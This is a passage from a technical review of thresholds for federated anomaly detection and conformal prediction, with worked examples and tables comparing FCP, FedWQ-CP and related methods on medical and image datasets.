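A client also has to estimate a local threshold from its own data. To keep false alarms at 5% on average, it needs at least 19 known images, and with exactly 19 it must set the threshold at their highest score. The actual false-alarm rate would then be between about 0.1% and 18% in 95% of such samples. With 1,000 images, the range would be 3.7% to 6.4%. A small client may therefore do better with a shared threshold, even if it doesn't quite suit that client's data.

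Recent anomaly detectors use both pooled and per-client thresholds. *Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026) uses a single pooled threshold for simplicity, set at the 99th percentile of an autoencoder's reconstruction errors on normal data. It calls a separate threshold for each sensor preferable when data differ strongly. *GCA* (2026) sets each client's threshold at a percentile of that client's training errors. Autoencoders usually reconstruct training data better than new data, so this threshold may be too low and cause extra false alarms.

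A server can also average the clients' thresholds, as *Federated Learning for Malware Detection in IoT Devices* (2021) does. The paper notes that the result differs from a threshold computed on the combined data, because the threshold formula uses the standard deviation. Averaging the thresholds leaves out the variance between clients, as averaging uncertainty scores does. Suppose two equal clients have normally distributed errors with means of 2 and 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation. The local thresholds are 3 and 7, so their average is 5. The combined data have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2.24, so their threshold is 6.24. The averaged threshold flags 84% of the second client's normal inputs, while the combined threshold flags 41%.

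*Enhanced Federated Anomaly Detection Through Autoencoders Using Summary Statistics-Based Thresholding* (Laridi, Palmer and Tam, 2024) compares shared and local thresholds on three datasets. In the non-identical split, six clients held different classes or clusters of normal data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

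| Threshold | Uses labelled anomalies | Shuttle, even split | Shuttle, non-identical | Credit card fraud, non-identical | Covertype, non-identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus standard deviation, averaged over clients | No | 0.984 | 0.384 | 0.856 | 0.712 |
| Mean plus standard deviation, local | No | 0.962 | 0.461 | 0.836 | 0.809 |
| Search, shared | Yes | 0.987 | 0.925 | 0.873 | 0.835 |
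| Search, local | Yes | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.871 | 0.856 |

The local search tries many thresholds on a client's validation data and keeps the one with the highest F1. In the shared search, which is the paper's method, clients send the server summary statistics of their errors. The server uses these statistics to find the range where normal and anomalous errors overlap, proposes thresholds in that range, and picks the one with the highest average F1.

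On Shuttle, the averaged threshold and the local version of the same rule both did badly once the clients differed. Both searches, which use labelled anomalies, stayed above 0.9, so access to those labels mattered more than whether clients shared a threshold. A hospital cannot collect labelled examples of a condition it does not anticipate. The local search did better than the shared one on Covertype, although Laridi and colleagues write that their shared search consistently outperforms the alternatives. They also trained a classifier to predict which clients would benefit from the shared threshold. Its accuracy was 89% on a random split of the results but only 68% on a dataset it had not trained on.

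### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold with a statistical guarantee, whatever the distribution of the scores. It normally returns a set of possible labels instead of a single one:

1. Choose a score $s(x,y)$ that is high when label $y$ fits image $x$ badly, such as 1 minus the model's probability for $y$.
2. Take $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training, called the calibration set, and compute each one's score with its correct label.
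3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores. The threshold $q$ is the $k$-th smallest, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new image, return every label whose score is at most $q$.

With 99 calibration images and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every disease with a probability of at least 30%. For an X-ray with probabilities of 55% for pneumonia, 40% for tuberculosis and 5% for tumour, the set is {pneumonia, tuberculosis}.

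The set $C(X)$ contains the correct label $Y$ with probability

$$1-\alpha\le P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\le 1-\alpha+\frac1{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes no tied scores. This probability is called coverage. The guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new one to be exchangeable, which means that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks, and it is at most $q$ for $k$ of them. In the example, the probability is 95/100.

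The same argument works for an uncertainty score that ignores the label. If the hospital flags images that score above $q$, the false-alarm rate on known images is at most $\alpha$ on average. Humbert, Le Bars and colleagues (2023) point out in *One-Shot Federated Conformal Prediction* that this average is over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, so the rate for one particular set can be much higher than $\alpha$.

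### A guarantee for the whole federation

Exchangeability fails when the calibration images come from one hospital and the new image comes from another with different patients. *Federated Conformal Predictors for Distributed Uncertainty Quantification* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) divided CIFAR-100 among 20 clients with five classes each. A threshold calibrated on one client gave the right coverage there but not across all clients.

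Their method, federated conformal prediction (FCP), uses a weaker assumption called partial exchangeability. With $K$ clients and $N$ calibration examples in total, a new input comes from client $k$ with probability $\lambda_k=(n_k+1)/(N+K)$, and it is then exchangeable with that client's own examples. The threshold is the $\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+K)\rceil$-th smallest of all the scores, and

$$1-\alpha\le P\big(Y\in C(X)\big)\le 1-\alpha+\frac{K}{N+K}.$$

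To prove the lower limit, suppose $m_k$ of client $k$'s scores are at or below the threshold. On average over calibration sets, coverage for a new input from that client is at least $m_k/(n_k+1)$. Weighting these bounds by $\lambda_k$ and summing over clients gives $\sum_k m_k/(N+K)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$. If the three hospitals contribute 600, 300 and 100 calibration images, the threshold for $\alpha=0.05$ is the 953rd smallest score, and coverage is between 95% and 95.3%.

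This guarantee applies to the federation as a whole, so the false-alarm rate could be 1% at one hospital and 9% at another. If a tenth of all known X-rays show tumours, the alarm could flag half of those X-rays and still accept 95% of known inputs.

Each client sends the server a compressed summary of its scores, so the server can find the threshold without collecting every score. On a dataset of skin images, the resulting threshold was close to the exact quantile. A plain average of the clients' quantiles, the method used in *Distribution-Free Federated Learning with Conformal Predictions* (2021), missed the target at lower confidence levels.

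Prediction sets can reach the target coverage and still be too large to be informative. On FashionMNIST with one class per client and a 90% coverage target, FCP's sets were 8.6 times as large with a FedAvg model as with a model trained on pooled data. They were 1.1 times as large with TCT, which adds a second training stage on a simpler, convex version of the model.

In FedCP-QQ, a method from Humbert and colleagues, each client sends the server only one number, a chosen quantile of its scores, and the server takes a quantile of those numbers. The method guarantees coverage when scores have the same distribution at every client. When the distributions differ, the guaranteed coverage falls by an amount that depends on the differences, which the server does not know. *Marginal and training-conditional guarantees in one-shot federated conformal prediction* (2024) extends the method to clients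 with unequal amounts of data.

### FedWQ-CP: a weighted average of quantiles

Nguyen and colleagues return to averaging, but weight each client by its number of calibration examples. In their method, FedWQ-CP, each client computes its own conformal threshold $q_k$ and sends it to the server with $n_k$. The server returns

$$\hat q=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{N}q_k,$$

which every client then uses with its own model.

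Averaging the clients' thresholds does not give the quantile of the pooled scores, because a quantile depends on how many scores lie below a value, and averaging thresholds does not average those counts. Suppose two clients have equal amounts of data, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 at client A and from 0 to 10 at client B.

| Threshold | Value | Coverage at A | Coverage at B | Overall coverage |
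|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local quantiles | 0.95 and 9.5 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Quantile of pooled scores | 9 | 100% | 90% | 95% |
| Mean of local quantiles | 5.2 | 100% | 52% | 76% |

If client B had only a tenth of the calibration data, the weighted mean would be 1.8, and coverage at B would be 18%. In Humbert and colleagues' experiments, where clients' data were alike, averaging quantiles instead made the prediction sets too large, possibly because of outliers.

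Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and call the average a heuristic. They give no coverage guarantee for finite samples, and their limiting result requires the clients' calibration distributions to become alike. The case for FedWQ-CP therefore rests on experiments, which used six clients and a 95% coverage target. For classification, three clients had convolutional networks trained for five passes, and three had simple linear models trained for one. They report medians of ten runs.

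| Dataset | FedWQ-CP, lowest client | FedWQ-CP, average | FedWQ-CP, labels per set | FCP, average | FCP, labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 99.8% | 3.00 | 100.0% | 7.28 |
| FashionMNIST | 99.0% | 99.4% | 3.49 | 100.0% | 5.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 96.2% | 5.82 | 97.5% | 6.46 |
| DermaMNIST | 96.8% | 96.8% | 3.52 | 98.4% | 4.18 |
| BloodMNIST | 97.7% | 98.2% | 3.11 | 99.8% | 4.96 |
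| TissueMNIST | 94.1% | 95.0% | 4.84 | 96.3% | 5.21 |

FedWQ-CP gave smaller prediction sets than FCP on all six datasets, and no client's median coverage fell below 94%. However, its coverage on MNIST was well above the target, which meant that its sets held three possible labels for an average digit. In a test on retinal images, with about 54 calibration images per client, using an unweighted average left the weak models' coverage below the target.

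The experiment is much easier than a federation with label skew. All six clients trained on one shared dataset and were tested on the same images. Only their calibration data differed, with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.3. No client's training data was missing classes, and no server averaged the models. FCP's guarantee also doesn't cover this comparison, because it assumes that new inputs come from the same distributions as the clients' calibration data.

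### Coverage at each client

The guarantee has to hold for the clinic separately to rule out a 9% false-alarm rate there. *Efficient Federated Conformal Prediction with Group-Conditional Guarantee* (2026) provides coverage for every group in a list fixed in advance. If the groups do not overlap, a separate threshold for each is enough, but treating each hospital as a group brings back the problem of small samples. *FedCF* (2025), which aims for similar coverage across patient groups, derives a minimum of $2K/c$ calibration examples for each group and label, where $c$ is the allowed gap. With three hospitals ($K = 3$) and an allowed gap of 5 percentage points ($c = 0.05$), the minimum is 120.

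A small client can instead use calibration scores from other clients. *Conformal Prediction for Federated Uncertainty Quantification Under Label Shift* (2023) weights each score by how common its class is at the target client compared with the calibration data. If tuberculosis makes up 30% of the pooled data and 60% of the clinic's, its scores count double. This assumes that a disease looks the same at every hospital, so it does not correct for different scanners. When Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with clients whose models also differed, its coverage was only 40%. *Multi-Agent Conformal Prediction with Personalized Statistical Validity* (2026) argues that existing weighted methods correct average coverage but not its variation between calibration sets, and proposes a method that corrects both.

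### Recalibrating probabilities

A federation can also try to make the model's probabilities comparable before it sets a threshold. The standard tool, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a number $T$ fitted on validation data. *FedCal* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) has each client fit a small function, called a scaler, that adjusts the model's outputs to that client's data. The server averages the scalers' parameters into a global scaler, so it needs no validation data of its own. The paper reports a global calibration error 48% lower on average than the best competing method's.

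Peng and colleagues also prove that label skew can keep the global model's calibration error above a bound proportional to $1/R^2$ after $R$ rounds of training. This bound shrinks toward zero as training continues, so it doesn't imply that the error is permanent. *Private Federated Multiclass Post-hoc Calibration* (2025) finds that existing recalibration methods reduce accuracy when applied naively to non-identical clients. Its modified binning method, which adjusts probabilities within intervals, worked better than scaling under strong skew, but scaling worked better once the researchers added noise to protect users' privacy.

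Local recalibration can make a shared threshold inconsistent across clients. If the model outputs logits of 4, 0 and 0 for an X-ray, the predictive entropy is 0.18 at a client with temperature $T=1$ and 0.67 at a client with $T=2$. A threshold of 0.5 would flag the X-ray only at the second client, so the federation should set the threshold after recalibration.

### Coverage on unfamiliar inputs

A conformal threshold controls the false alarm rate on inputs like the calibration data, but it doesn't guarantee that the detector will flag any particular share of unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a detector returns a random number between 0 and 1 for every X-ray. With a threshold of 0.95, it flags 5% of known images, as intended, but it also misses 95% of unfamiliar images, such as those showing collapsed lungs.

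Prediction sets have the same limitation. No set can contain the right answer for a collapsed lung if that isn't one of the network's labels, and a confident network may return only "pneumonia", so a small set isn't evidence that the image is familiar. A new scanner can break the coverage guarantee even for known diseases, because its images are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set. To estimate how many collapsed lungs its alarm would miss, a hospital would have to test the alarm on images of collapsed lungs, or on other unfamiliar images it has reason to think are similar.
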